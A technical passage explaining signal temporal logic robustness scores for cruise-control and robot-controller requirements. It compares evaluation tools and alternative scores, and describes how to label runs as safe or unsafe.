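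An engineer can bound the error by working out how fast the quantity can change. If the gap changes by at most 10 m/s, it can't drop below 5 m between a reading of 9 m and one of 11 m a second later. It could fall 4 m in the first 0.4 s, but it would need the remaining 0.6 s to get back to 11 m. Requirement 1 would still hold, with a margin of zero. With ten readings a second, the gap could fall at most half a metre below the lower of two neighbouring readings. This bound doesn't hold for the motorcycle, because the gap jumps when a vehicle cuts in.

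Programs also make different assumptions about the time between readings. In discrete-time evaluation, only the readings count. In dense-time evaluation, the program fills in a value for every moment and computes the score over all of them. RTAMT offers both, and in dense time it holds each reading constant until the next one arrives. Breach, the toolbox in which Donzé and colleagues implemented their algorithm, joins the readings with straight lines. For Requirement 2 this choice reverses the verdict:

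| Evaluation | Period with the gap under 15 m | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Readings only | readings at 3, 4 and 5 s | +1 |
| Each reading held until the next | 3 s to 6 s | +1 |
| Straight lines between readings | 2.4 s to 5.8 s | −1 |

With straight lines, the gap drops below 15 m at 2.4 s and takes 3.4 s to recover, longer than the 3 s allowed. The worst window runs from 2.6 to 5.6 s. The gap is 14 m at both ends and smaller in between, so the score is 14 − 15 = −1 m.

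A gap normally changes gradually, so straight lines between the readings are probably more accurate here, and the real drive may well have broken the requirement by a few tenths of a second, even though +1 is a correct score for the eight readings. Holding each reading constant suits quantities that change in jumps, such as the selected gear. More frequent readings would settle most such cases, and a tester who can't get them should at least compute a close score both ways.

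### Runs that stop early

A recording may end before the formula's horizon, for instance because a simulator stops after a collision or the car is still driving. *Robust online monitoring of signal temporal logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for computing the interval of all scores that are still possible. The method replaces each missing reading with the interval between the lowest and highest values the quantity can take. It then applies the usual rules to the lower ends and to the upper ends. For "not", it flips the signs of the two ends and swaps them.

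If the radar can report gaps from 0 to 100 m, an unseen reading has a margin between −5 and 95 for "at least 5 m", and between −15 and 85 for "at least 15 m". The intervals for the cruise-control run then narrow as the readings come in:

| Readings up to | Requirement 1 | Requirement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | −5 to 7 | −15 to 15 |
| 4 s | −5 to 4 | −6 to 9 |
| 5 s | −5 to 4 | −4 to 2 |
| 6 s | −5 to 4 | exactly 1 |
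| 7 s | exactly 4 | exactly 1 |

The score of Requirement 2 is final after 6 s. The last reading affects only the window that starts at 4 s, and this window already contains a margin of 1. The score of Requirement 1 is not final until the last reading, because the gap could still drop to zero. New readings can narrow the interval of possible scores but never widen it.

When the upper end falls below zero, the run has definitely violated the requirement, and a tester can stop the simulation. The failing test run from the previous section, in which the gap is still 13 m at 6 s, reaches this point a second before its end, with a final score of −2. Deshmukh and colleagues tried stopping early on industrial car models and on an automatic grader for an online course. In most experiments this saved 10 to 20 per cent of the simulation time, which was typically several hours, and the extra computation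 added less than 1 per cent.

The interval is useless for some formulas that have no time limit. "The gap always eventually returns to 15 m" could still be true or false after any finite drive, so every score remains possible. For such formulas, Deshmukh and colleagues compute a separate, nominal score from the readings so far, as if the run had ended there.

Other programs return a single number for an unfinished run, and the number depends on how they treat the missing part. ScanSTL, Alcan's program, cuts each window off at the last reading. After 4 s of the cruise-control run, this gives Requirement 2 a score of −6, although the car still has time to recover and the complete run scores +1. If a window lies entirely after the last reading, "always" gets a score of plus infinity and "eventually" minus infinity. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) instead extends the recording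 with made-up values. The user can repeat the last reading or insert a large negative number, and both options also give −6 after 4 s.

RTAMT can score live data by waiting until it has all the readings it needs. Yamaguchi and colleagues rewrite the formula to refer to the past, and the program reports the score for each starting moment one horizon later, which is 7 s for Requirement 2. A learned model can instead forecast the missing readings, which gives an earlier answer that can be wrong.

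### What the tools compute

The main programs all compute the standard score but offer different things around it:

| Tool | Between readings | Also computes |
|---|---|---|
| RTAMT | ignored, or each reading held | scores that separate inputs from outputs |
| Breach | straight lines | exact crossing times on those lines |
| STLCG++ | ignored | smoothed scores; gradients for readings and time bounds |
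| ScanSTL | ignored | gradients for readings |

RTAMT is a Python library with an optional, faster C++ version, and it connects to common robotics and simulation software. One of its additional scores, output robustness, treats a system's inputs as fixed and measures how much the outputs alone would have to change to flip the verdict. Yamaguchi and colleagues give an example in which a system must grant every request within 5 time units. The request signal peaks 1 unit below the threshold that counts as a request, so the run contains no requests. The standard score is +1, which looks like a modest success. The output robustness is infinite because no change to the outputs could break the rule, which shows that the run satisfied it vacuously.

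STLCG++ and ScanSTL also compute gradients, which show how much the score would change if a given reading changed slightly. For Requirement 2, the gradient is 1 for the reading at 6 s and 0 for all the others, because only that reading determines the score. Planning and training programs use gradients to find changes that raise the score. They often work better with an approximate minimum, which STLCG++ also provides. At one setting, the approximation gives 3.83 m for Requirement 1 instead of 4 m, so a tester should use the exact minimum for the final verdict.

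Graphics processors work best when a program handles many moments at the same time, but Lemire's queue handles them one after another. STLCG++ copies the whole signal for every starting moment, hides the readings outside each window, and takes all the maxima at once. This is fast but uses a lot of memory. If the window is as long as the recording, doubling the length of both quadruples the memory needed for "always" and "eventually" and multiplies it by eight for "until".

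ScanSTL avoids this by cutting the signal into blocks as long as the window. The margins of "at least 15 m" form two blocks of four: 15, 9, 2, −3 and −6, −4, 1, 6. For each position, the program computes the largest value from there to the end of the block and the largest from the start of the block to there. Any window consists of the end of one block and the start of the next, so its maximum is the larger of two of these values. For the window from 3 to 6 s, they are −3 from the first block and 1 from the second, which gives 1, as before. The processor can work on all blocks at once, and the memory grows only in proportion to the length of the recording.

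Alcan compared ScanSTL with STLCG++ on nine formulas, using recordings of 512 readings. On an ordinary processor, ScanSTL was on average 243 times as fast at computing scores and 104 times as fast at computing gradients. However, Alcan was testing his own program, and STLCG++ was at a disadvantage without a graphics processor. Speed matters most to someone who computes the score thousands of times while planning or training. For judging finished recordings, how a program treats the time between readings matters more.

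Time bounds in STLCG++ and ScanSTL are in readings, while those in the written requirement are in seconds. The two are the same at one reading per second, but at ten per second, someone who copies the 3 from Requirement 2 unchanged gives the car 0.3 s to recover instead of 3 s.

### When a second program disagrees

The ARCH-COMP organisers have rechecked the teams' results since 2021. Each team submits the inputs that it claims make the system violate a requirement. A separate program checks that the inputs are within the permitted range, that the verdict is correct and that the reported score agrees with the verdict. In the 2026 round, Khandait and colleagues found the causes of some of the disagreements.

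One cause was discrete-time evaluation. The tool FalCAuN converts signals into sequences of symbols so that it can apply methods for finite-state machines. In the five-car model, its input points are 5 s apart. If an "eventually" condition holds only briefly between two observed points, FalCAuN can miss it and report a violation that never occurred. The tool can account for the highest and lowest values between points, but this prevents such errors only if the formula has no nested time operators. The example that Khandait and colleagues give has three nested operators. It requires that, at every moment from 0 to 65 s, a 5 s period in which the last two cars stay at least 8 units apart begins within the next 30 s.

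The other cause was rounding. The fuel-control requirement from the previous section applies only while the throttle angle is below 61.2 degrees. The checker rejected some inputs from the tool ARIsTEO because they contained an angle of exactly 61.2. The angles in the original tests had all been lower, but some were rounded up to 61.2 when the team exported them to a text file, because the competition had limited the number of digits to keep the files small. Khandait and colleagues concluded that ARIsTEO and the checker were both correct for the values each had used.

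Other disagreements remain unexplained. Under the competition's restricted input format, a search method called Part-X reported violations of two fuel-control requirements in all ten attempts for each, but the checker confirmed none of them. The checker also failed to confirm several results for the levitating magnet. The organisers plan to examine the remaining cases and consider whether the checker has bugs.

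## What the sign and size of the score mean

The cruise-control run scored +4 m on Requirement 1, which requires the gap to be at least 5 m at all times. The plus sign means that the run met the requirement. The 4 means that any other run also meets it if its gap differs from the recorded one by less than 4 m at every moment. Both statements follow from theorems whose conditions a tester has to check.

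### Why the sign gives the verdict

Researchers call the link between sign and verdict soundness, and *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states it as a theorem.

The proof starts with the predicates and then covers the operators that combine them. A predicate's margin is positive only if the condition holds, and negative only if it fails. "Not" reverses both the truth value and the sign, so they still agree. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, which is positive only if both parts are true, and negative only if at least one is false. "Always" applies the same rule to many moments. "Or" and "eventually" take the larger score, which is positive only if at least one part or moment is true, and negative only if all are false. Since every operator preserves the agreement between sign and truth value, the whole formula does too.

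A score of exactly zero doesn't show whether a statement is true or false. If the gap is exactly 5 m, "the gap is at least 5 m" is true and scores 0. Its negation, "the gap is not at least 5 m", is false but also scores 0, because changing the sign of zero has no effect. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) therefore treats zero as inconclusive. Zeros are most likely with rounded data, such as distances in whole metres, and a tester who gets one has to apply the true-or-false rules directly.

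The theorem also assumes that the verdict and the score use the same definition of "until".

### How much a run can change

The guarantee about size needs a distance between two trajectories. The usual choice is the largest difference between them at any single moment. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that a small distance between trajectories means a small difference between their scores. For two trajectories x and y,

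$$|\rho(x) - \rho(y)| \;\le\; L \cdot \max_t |x(t) - y(t)|$$

Here L is the largest ratio of a change in a margin to the change in the signal that causes it. For Requirement 1, L is 1, because shortening the gap by 1 m reduces the margin by 1 m.

The inequality holds because minima and maxima can't amplify a change. If two numbers each change by at most 1, their minimum also changes by at most 1, and so does their maximum. "Not" only changes the sign. However many operators the formula contains, its score can't change by more than the largest change in any margin.

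If every gap in the cruise-control run had been 3.9 m shorter, the smallest would have been 9 − 3.9 = 5.1 m, and the run would still have passed. If only the reading at 4 s had been 4.1 m shorter, that gap would have been 4.9 m, and the run would have failed. Likewise, the failing test run for Requirement 2, in which the gap recovers too slowly, scored −2 m, so any run that stays less than 2 m away from it also fails.

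A tester can compare the score with the measurement error to see whether the error could change the result. If the radar is accurate to within 0.5 m, a score of +4 m means the true gaps met the requirement, but with a score of +0.3 m they may have broken it.

The check needs more care when L is larger than 1. Suppose the recording contains the positions of both cars, and a program subtracts them to get the gap. An error of 1 m in each position can change the gap by 2 m, so a score of 4 m covers only errors of less than 2 m in each position. Or suppose the gap must be at least the car's stopping distance when braking at 6 m/s², which is its speed squared divided by 12. This distance is about 60.8 m at 27 m/s and about 65.3 m at 28 m/s, so an error of 1 m/s in the speed changes the margin by more than 4 m, and a score of 4 m does not cover it.

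Delays also limit the guarantee. If the whole cruise-control run had happened one second later, the gap at 2 s would have been 24 m instead of 17 m. This 7 m difference is larger than the score, so the guarantee doesn't cover the delayed run, even though its smallest gap is still 9 m.

### Why the score can understate the distance

The score never exceeds the true distance to the nearest trajectory with the opposite verdict, but it can be much smaller. *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) explains that the exact distance would be desirable but not feasible to compute. The recursive rules handle each part of a formula separately, so they miss connections between the parts.

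For example, a designer may allow a gap under 15 m as long as the car is braking at 1 m/s² or more. There are two natural ways to write this:

- The gap is at least 15 m, or the car is braking at 1 m/s² or more.
- The gap is at least 15 m, or the gap is under 15 m and the car is braking at 1 m/s² or more.

The rule "the gap is at least 15 m, or the car is braking at 1 m/s² or more" can also be written as "the gap is at least 15 m, or the gap is below 15 m and the car is braking at 1 m/s² or more". Both versions are true in exactly the same situations, but their scores can differ. When the gap is 15.5 m and the car is braking at 3 m/s², the shorter version scores the larger of 0.5 and 2, which is 2. In the longer version, the part after the first "or" scores the smaller of −0.5 and 2, which is −0.5, so the whole formula scores 0.5. Breaking the rule would require the gap to shrink by more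 than 0.5 m and the braking to weaken by more than 2 m/s², so the true distance to a violation, measured by the larger change, is 2. Two testers who write the same requirement differently can therefore report different scores for the same run, although they will agree on whether it passed.

The score can also understate how much the controller would have to change. In another request-and-grant example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, a run that fails to grant a request scores −1, because lowering the request signal by 1 would cancel the request. The output robustness, which holds the request fixed, is −2.

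### What one worst moment leaves out

For a plain "always" requirement, the score depends only on the worst reading. A car that follows at 4 m scores −1 m on Requirement 1 whether it does so for one second or for a minute. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a car that has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. One possible path returns to the lane afterwards and another does not. Both have the same score because their greatest distance from the lane is the same.

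The robustness score does not measure harm. A gap of 4 m gives the same margin in a traffic jam and on a motorway, but a car covers 4 m in about 2.9 s at 5 km/h and in 0.12 s at 120 km/h. Harm is also not generally proportional to the size of a breach. Halder and colleagues point out that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h may make no practical difference, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much more serious. Their planner therefore sorts violations into severity levels, whose boundaries an engineer chooses for each requirement.

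The score also doesn't measure how likely a violation is. One policy might keep a gap of exactly 6 m on every drive, so that it always scores +1 m and never breaks the requirement. Another might average +4 m but range from −3 m to +11 m, so it sometimes breaks the requirement despite its higher average.

### Comparing quantities with different units

Two requirements in the ARCH-COMP competition apply to the same car with an automatic gearbox. As Khandait and colleagues list them, the speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 s and the engine must stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm) for the first 10 s. Suppose the speed is in km/h, and a run exceeds the speed limit by 5 km/h and the engine limit by 100 rpm:

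| | Engine speed | Road speed | Larger breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −100 | −5 | engine speed |
| Divided by the limit | −0.021 | −0.042 | road speed |

If an engineer joins the two requirements with "and", the raw score of the run is −100. This compares revolutions per minute with kilometres per hour, and the engine requirement determines the score only because its numbers are larger. The score would still be −100 if the speed exceeded its limit by 90 km/h.

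Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem, in which one signal can mask another when their units differ. The masking can be worse in an implication, such as the earlier rule that the speed stays below 35 for 4 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm. If the engine peaks at 3,500 rpm, the condition fails by 500 and the whole formula scores +500. The score is the same whether the car reaches 30 or 45 in those four seconds, so a program that searches for violations by lowering the score gets no guidance about speed.

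Dividing each margin by its limit removes the units, but this can't be done when the limit is zero, as in the requirement that an aircraft's altitude stays above 0. The result also depends on where the scale starts. A temperature 5 degrees over a limit of 100 °C is 5 per cent too high, but in kelvins the limit is about 373 and the same excess is 1.3 per cent.

Better divisors are breaches that the engineers consider equally serious. If they judge 200 rpm over the limit to be as bad as 20 km/h over, the engine speed score becomes −0.5 and the vehicle speed score −0.25, so engine speed is again the larger breach. Because the divisors depend on the engineers' judgement, a tester should report them with the scores.

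Normalisation does not change the sign of the score, because dividing a margin by a positive number leaves its sign the same. The perturbation guarantee still holds in the new units. If each margin is divided by its limit, a score of +0.05 guarantees that the requirement is still met when each signal changes by less than 5 per cent of its limit, which is 237.5 rpm and 6 km/h.

Engineers can also set the scale from the observed scores. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) describes a search method that works on one part of an "and" or "or" formula at a time, choosing the part by comparing progress on each after normalising by the scores seen so far. This scale suits a search but is poor for reporting results, because it depends on which runs the program tried.

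QB-robustness, a score introduced with the search tool ForeSee, avoids the comparison by combining quantitative scores with true-or-false verdicts. The program selects a sequence of sub-formulas that leads down through the specification, and computes a number only for those. For the two limits above, it might compute −100 rpm for the engine and only check whether the speed requirement is true or false, so it never takes the minimum of a number in rpm and a number in km/h. The result still shows whether the run satisfies the specification, but its size describes only the selected part. Khandait and colleagues note that some selections work better than others.

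### Measuring time instead of distance

Time robustness, Donzé and Maler's measure of tolerance to shifts in time, replaces the margin m of each predicate with a duration. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) points out that they did not analyse its properties further or use it to design controllers. In the version for delays, the duration is

$$\theta(t) = \operatorname{sgn}(m(t)) \cdot \max\{\tau \ge 0 : m \text{ has the same sign from } t-\tau \text{ to } t\}$$

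where sgn is +1 for a margin of zero or more and −1 for a negative margin. A matching version for events that come too early looks forward from t instead of back. Minima and maxima then combine these durations as they do margins.

Suppose the gap must be at least 15 m at some moment from 4 to 7 s. The cruise-control run scores +6 m, because the gap reaches 21 m at 7 s. Its time robustness is 1 s, because the gap returns to at least 15 m at 6 s, one second before the deadline. A delay of just over 1 s could therefore cause a failure, despite the 6 m margin.

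The sign of a non-zero time score is reliable, but zeros are more common than with the standard score. In a recording with one reading per second, a breach that lasts a single reading has a duration of 0, so even a collision can score zero. The first reading of a faultless run can also score zero, because no reading precedes it. A tester who counts zero as a pass would miss short violations.

Time robustness also ignores depth, so a gap that is too short for three seconds scores the same whether it falls short by 10 cm or 5 m. Halder and colleagues tested a variant that measures both forward and backward in time, using a simulated intersection where a car had to move aside for an ambulance. The planner steered the car off the road and did not bring it back. A path that comes closer to the lane without reaching it within the planning period scores no higher, so the score did little to guide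 the car back.

The researchers' own score adds a weighted duration to the size of the margin and keeps the standard minimum and maximum. Its sign is reliable. With this score, the car in the same scenario moved aside quickly and then returned to its lane. However, the score requires a weight for trading distance against time. A small weight makes the planner limit the depth of a violation, and a large one makes it limit the duration.

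### Smoothed scores

Smoothed scores, which serve planning and training programs that need gradients, let every reading contribute a little. For margins m₁ to m_n, Halder and colleagues use these formulas:

$$\text{smooth min} = -\frac{1}{\nu}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\nu m_i} \qquad\qquad \text{smooth max} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, e^{\nu m_i}}{\sum_i e^{\nu m_i}}$$

A larger ν brings both values closer to the exact ones. With ν = 10 the difference for Requirement 1 is negligible.

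Neither smooth formula can exceed the exact value. A positive smooth score therefore proves that the run satisfies the STL formula, provided that "not" applies only to predicates. A negative score is possible whether or not the run satisfies it. For example, if two readings both have a margin of 0.1 m and ν is 1, the run passes but its smooth minimum is about −0.59 m. The error can be as large as log(n)/ν for n readings, so the maximum error grows with the length of the recording. With ν = 10, it is at most 0.21 m for 8 readings but 0.89 m for 7,000.

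### Averages and totals

Averaged scores account for how long a breach lasts. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) introduced one such score, and researchers have proposed many since. With the simplest method, averaging all the margins, a positive score no longer guarantees that the run met the requirement. If the gap in the cruise-control run had fallen to 4 m at 4 s, the run would have violated Requirement 1, but its average margin would still have been about +11.9 m.

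The arithmetic-geometric mean avoids this by treating violations separately. For "always" and "and", it is

$$\begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_i \min(m_i, 0) & \text{if the smallest margin is 0 or less} \\[2ex] \sqrt[n]{\prod_i (1+m_i)} - 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If any reading fails, the formula uses only the failing readings, though n still counts the successful ones. The score is then negative, so its sign is reliable. "Eventually" and "or" use the same formula with the signs of all inputs and of the result reversed.

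The generalised mean, or power mean, adds an exponent p. If any reading fails, the score is

$$-\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\min(m_i,0)|^{p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

and otherwise it is the corresponding mean of the positive margins, which can have its own exponent. For violations, p = 1 gives the same result as the arithmetic-geometric mean. Larger values give deep breaches more influence. The sign is again reliable.

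The next table compares the scores for three runs of eight readings each. The requirement is a gap of at least 5 m at all times, and every reading outside the breach is 20 m. The time score is the version of the robustness score for delays.

| Score | 4 m for one reading | 4 m for five readings in a row | 0 m for one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| Time robustness | 0 | −4 | 0 |
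| Smooth minimum, ν = 1 | −1.00 | −2.61 | −5.00 |
| Share of readings in breach | −0.13 | −0.63 | −0.13 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | −0.13 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| Power mean, p = 2 | −0.35 | −0.79 | −1.77 |

The arithmetic-geometric mean gives a collision the same score as five seconds at a gap of 4 m. The power mean with p = 2 ranks the collision as worse, but choosing the exponent means judging how serious deep breaches are compared with long ones.

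Averages also depend on the length of the recording. One second at 4 m scores −0.1 in a ten-second run and −0.001 in a run of 1,000 seconds, so a policy can improve its score if the tester simply lets it drive for longer. A cumulative score avoids this by adding up the breaches without dividing by n:

$$\Delta t \sum_i \min(m_i, 0)$$

If Δt is the time between readings, one second at 4 m gives −1 metre-second and one minute at 4 m gives −60 metre-seconds. The sign is reliable for a plain "always" requirement, but the totals are comparable only between runs of similar length, because longer runs can accumulate more breaches.

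The perturbation guarantee does not hold for averages. The cruise-control run has an arithmetic-geometric mean of about 10.8 for Requirement 1, but shortening a single gap by little more than 4 m violates the requirement. The mean also depends on the unit of distance, because the formula adds 1 to each margin, which is 1 m if the margins are in metres but only 1 cm if they are in centimetres.

Averaging across different requirements can also understate a violation. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one part of an "and" fails by 100 and the other succeeds by 0.1. The power mean with p = 1 is −50, half the actual violation, because the unrelated requirement holds. Averaging over time within each requirement and then taking the exact minimum across requirements avoids this.

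### Weights, priorities and predictions

A weighted score multiplies the parts of a formula by chosen numbers. For "and", one version is

$$\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi) = \min\big(w_1\,\rho(\varphi),\; w_2\,\rho(\psi)\big)$$

Dividing by the limits, as in the gearbox example, is the same as using weights of 1/4,750 and 1/120. Weights can also express importance, such as by making a collision count more than a late arrival. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) proves that its weighted score agrees with the true-or-false verdict, using the fact that positive weights leave every sign unchanged. Choosing weights is difficult, however. Halder and colleagues warn that suitable weights vary greatly between scenarios and that people easily misinterpret them.

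One method keeps a separate score for each requirement and ranks the requirements by priority. It compares two paths on the most important requirement first and moves to the next only if there is a tie. This ordering is too sensitive when it uses exact numbers. A path with violations of 3.005 and 100 would rank ahead of one with violations of 3.006 and 2, because a difference of 0.001 in the more important requirement outweighs any difference in the other. The method therefore groups violations into levels of severity, so that 3.005 and 3.006 count as equal.

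In the example with the broken-down vehicle, the requirements are to avoid a collision, make progress and stay in the lane, in that order of priority. The path that returns to the lane has violation levels of 0, 1 and 1, and the one that doesn't return has 0, 1 and 2. A path that never leaves the lane but makes little progress has 0, 5 and 0, so it ranks below both. A tester can rank a learned policy's behaviour the same way, without adding metres to revolutions per minute or comparing the two.

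All the scores so far take each margin from the recorded values alone. A gap of 9 m has a margin of +4 m for Requirement 1 whether the car is closing in at 5 m/s or dropping back at 5 m/s. Model-predictive robustness replaces the margin of a predicate with a value based on predicted futures. In a simplified form, a program simulates many continuations from the current moment and finds the share p in which the condition holds:

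$$\rho = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the condition holds now} \\ -(1-p) & \text{if it fails now} \end{cases}$$

A score based on a model of how the car and the surrounding traffic behave would be lower for a car that is closing in than for one that is dropping back. It would also put all predicates on a common scale, which reduces the problem of comparing predicates with different units. However, the size of the score would no longer give a distance to violation, and it would be only as good as the model. The sign would be reliable if it came from the recorded state, though a learned approximation of the score could get it wrong.

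### Choosing a score

Computing time is rarely a reason to prefer one score over another. In tests by Halder and colleagues on 1,750 traffic scenarios, scoring one trajectory for the lane requirement took 0.87 microseconds with the standard score and at most 1.64 microseconds with the ten alternatives. The tests did not include model-predictive robustness, which requires simulations that can take far longer.

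A sensible default is to compute the standard score separately for each requirement, using its sign to judge whether the policy met the requirement and its size to judge how close the policy came to violating it, and to add a second number if duration or timing matters.

| What the tester needs | Score | Is the sign reliable? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict and the error it can withstand | Standard | Yes, except at zero | Reports one worst moment |
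| One score for quantities in different units | Normalised or weighted | Yes, with positive weights | Someone has to justify the scales |
| A search that units can't mislead | QB-robustness | Yes | Size describes only the selected part |
| The delay a run can tolerate | Time robustness | Yes, except at zero, which is common | Ignores depth |
| Depth and duration together | Margin plus weighted duration | Yes | Needs a weight |
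| Gradients for planning or training | Smooth minimum and maximum | Only when positive | Error grows with the number of readings |
| The average severity of a breach | Arithmetic-geometric or power mean | Yes | Long runs dilute short breaches |
| The total severity of a breach | Cumulative | Yes, for a plain "always" | Only runs of similar length are comparable |
| A ranking by importance | Separate scores in order of priority | Yes, for each requirement | Needs levels of severity |
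| Whether a situation is getting worse | Model-predictive | Yes, if taken from the recorded state | Needs a good model of traffic |

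## Labelling a controller's behaviour as safe or unsafe

A label is either a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" or the robustness score itself, and it applies to a whole run or to a single step. Testers count labelled runs to compare controllers, and they train networks on labelled steps to predict violations. The label for a whole run follows almost directly from the robustness score, but labelling a single step is harder because the score describes the whole run.

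### Why use the score

A program can use the score to label thousands of runs that nobody has watched. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) treats the score as a function of the starting state and the controller, for a given requirement and given physics, so anyone who runs the function again with the same inputs gets the same label. If the simulator includes random traffic or sensor noise, the tester also has to save the random seed, the number the simulator uses to generate them.

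Labelling behaviour by its robustness score makes controllers comparable. A tester can start two cruise-control policies from the same hundred situations, with the car in front behaving the same way, and any difference in the labels then comes from the policies. Someone who disputes a label can check the written requirement and find the measurement that determined the score.

The robustness score is graded, unlike a yes-or-no label, and this helps most when violations are rare. A network trained on scores can learn to distinguish a 5.1 m gap from a 30 m gap using only safe runs.

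The tester should label each run as safe or unsafe before counting the results, because an average robustness score can hide violations. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* compared controllers for an aircraft's airspeed, some of which had a shield, a program that corrects the policy's actions. Each controller had 20 runs in each scenario. In the hardest scenario, the best shielded controller met the requirement in 95 per cent of its runs, over 30 percentage points more than the policy without a shield, although their mean scores were similar.

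### Reward, collision flags and human judgement

The most readily available alternative is the accumulated reward, which the training algorithm already computes, but it can be a very poor guide to safety. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, trained policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. A run may exceed the limit for at most 25 time steps. Two training methods produced policies with almost the same average reward, but the policy with the slightly higher reward (1,620 against 1,611) exceeded the limit for an average of 284 time steps per run, compared with 17 for the other.

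Reward is still the better measure of how well a policy does its job. A cruise controller that never moves the car meets both cruise-control requirements, and only a performance measure will show that it is useless.

A collision flag records whether a simulator or a contact sensor registered a crash. It is the better label when the aim is to detect crashes themselves, because it needs no threshold and can catch events between radar readings. If a motorcycle cut in and hit the car at 4.5 s, a bumper sensor would register the impact even though the radar log showed nothing unusual. But until its first crash, a policy that misses other cars by 10 cm gets the same flags as one that stays 30 m back, and a fairly good policy may take thousands of runs to crash.

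Human judgement works best when whether a behaviour is safe depends on circumstances that are hard to put into a formula. Low and colleagues give the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. This may be acceptable at low speed but not at high speed on a clear road or in bad weather. A person watching the drive can take the pothole, the speed and the weather into account, while a formula would need a measured quantity and a threshold for each. However, people are slow, and two people may disagree about the same drive.

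Human labels can also help produce a formula. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts with a small set of runs already marked safe or unsafe and an STL template whose numbers are missing. The algorithm finds the numbers while it trains a policy. These policies produced about as many safe runs as policies trained with the true constraints. This saves the expert from choosing thresholds, but someone still has to know what form the requirement should take.

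### From runs to labels

The tester runs the policy from a range of starting states and saves the full trajectories, seeds and policy version. A program then scores every run on each requirement separately, so that a requirement with larger units can't mask a violation of another.

The natural threshold for the robustness score is zero, because it matches the true-or-false verdict. A threshold above zero adds a safety margin, and a band around zero sets aside runs whose scores measurement error could have moved across zero. Here are five made-up drives, labelled on Requirement 1 in these three ways. The last column assumes a radar accurate to within 0.5 m.

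| Smallest gap (m) | Score (m) | Threshold of 0 | Threshold of 2 m | Band of 0.5 m around zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | +4.0 | safe | safe | safe |
| 6.0 | +1.0 | safe | unsafe | safe |
| 5.3 | +0.3 | safe | unsafe | uncertain |
| 4.8 | −0.2 | unsafe | unsafe | uncertain |
| 0.0 | −5.0 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

The choice of threshold can greatly change the percentage of a policy's runs that are labelled safe. In *MORTAR*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested a robot arm that holds a tray and has to keep a ball near its centre from 1 to 5 s into the run. One controller succeeded in 98 per cent of its runs with a tolerance of 0.25 m, but in only 21 per cent with a tolerance of 0.1 m. For this requirement, tightening the tolerance by 0.15 m lowers every score by 0.15 m, so a tester could get the stricter labels from the original scores by raising the threshold from 0 to 0.15 m.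 A report that gives a percentage of safe runs therefore has to give the threshold too.

Testers should recheck runs that score close to zero. They can repeat these runs with more frequent readings, or compute the score under both assumptions about the time between readings, which gave +1 and −1 for the same cruise-control run. Runs that remain doubtful can form a third class. Runs with scores near zero are also the hardest to predict. When Low and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probability that a run was acceptable, its estimates varied most for runs close to the limit. Dropping such runs from the test data would make the network look more accurate than it is, so testers should report its results on them separately.

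A good controller produces few violations, so a network has few examples of them to learn from. Researchers usually create more by adding random noise to the controller's actions or by starting from harder situations. The noise takes the system into unfamiliar states, but these are not always unsafe, so the label must still come from the robustness score.

Balanced data are useful for training but misleading about how often things go wrong. The ball-balancing controller failed in 2 per cent of its ordinary runs and in 21 per cent with noise. Suppose a program recognises 90 per cent of unsafe runs and 90 per cent of safe ones:

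| Out of 1,000 runs | Unsafe runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With noise | 210 | 189 | 79 | 71% |
| Without noise | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The program is equally good in both rows, but in ordinary use about five out of six alarms would be false. The tester should therefore keep a second test set from the unmodified controller and use it to estimate failure rates and alarm rates.

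Last, a person should check a sample of the labels by hand, ideally judging each run before seeing its label. The sample should include runs from both classes, runs close to the threshold, and runs that passed only because the condition of an implication never occurred. Even a few wrong labels can lead to a policy that exceeds its safety limit. Low and colleagues trained policies for Hopper, a simulated robot, with a cost limit of 25. The average cost was 18 with correct labels, 34 when they flipped 5 per cent of the labels, and 49 when they flipped 20 per cent. Another simulated robot, Ant, stayed within its limit at both error rates, so the effect depends on the task.

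### MORTAR: predicting the score of a robot's run

MORTAR, a program from 2024, monitors a trained robot controller, predicts whether each proposed action will lead to a failed run, and changes the action if so. Newer methods label single steps differently, but MORTAR illustrates the whole procedure.

Wang and colleagues used a simulated Franka robot arm and five tasks: reaching a point, stacking a cube, inserting a peg into a hole, balancing a ball on a tray and catching a thrown ball. For each task, they trained one controller with PPO and one with TRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms. They then ran each controller 5,000 times with noise added to its actions. Each run had 300 steps, which gives 1.5 million state-action pairs per controller.

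A program computed one STL score for each run and copied it to all 300 state-action pairs from that run. Wang and colleagues justify the copying on the grounds that the steps of a run are strongly correlated. A small neural network then learned to predict the score from a single state and action. An action counted as unsafe if its predicted score was below zero.

These are the results for the TRPO controllers, under the standard tolerances:

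| Task | Success without noise | Success with noise | Accuracy of the network | AUC |
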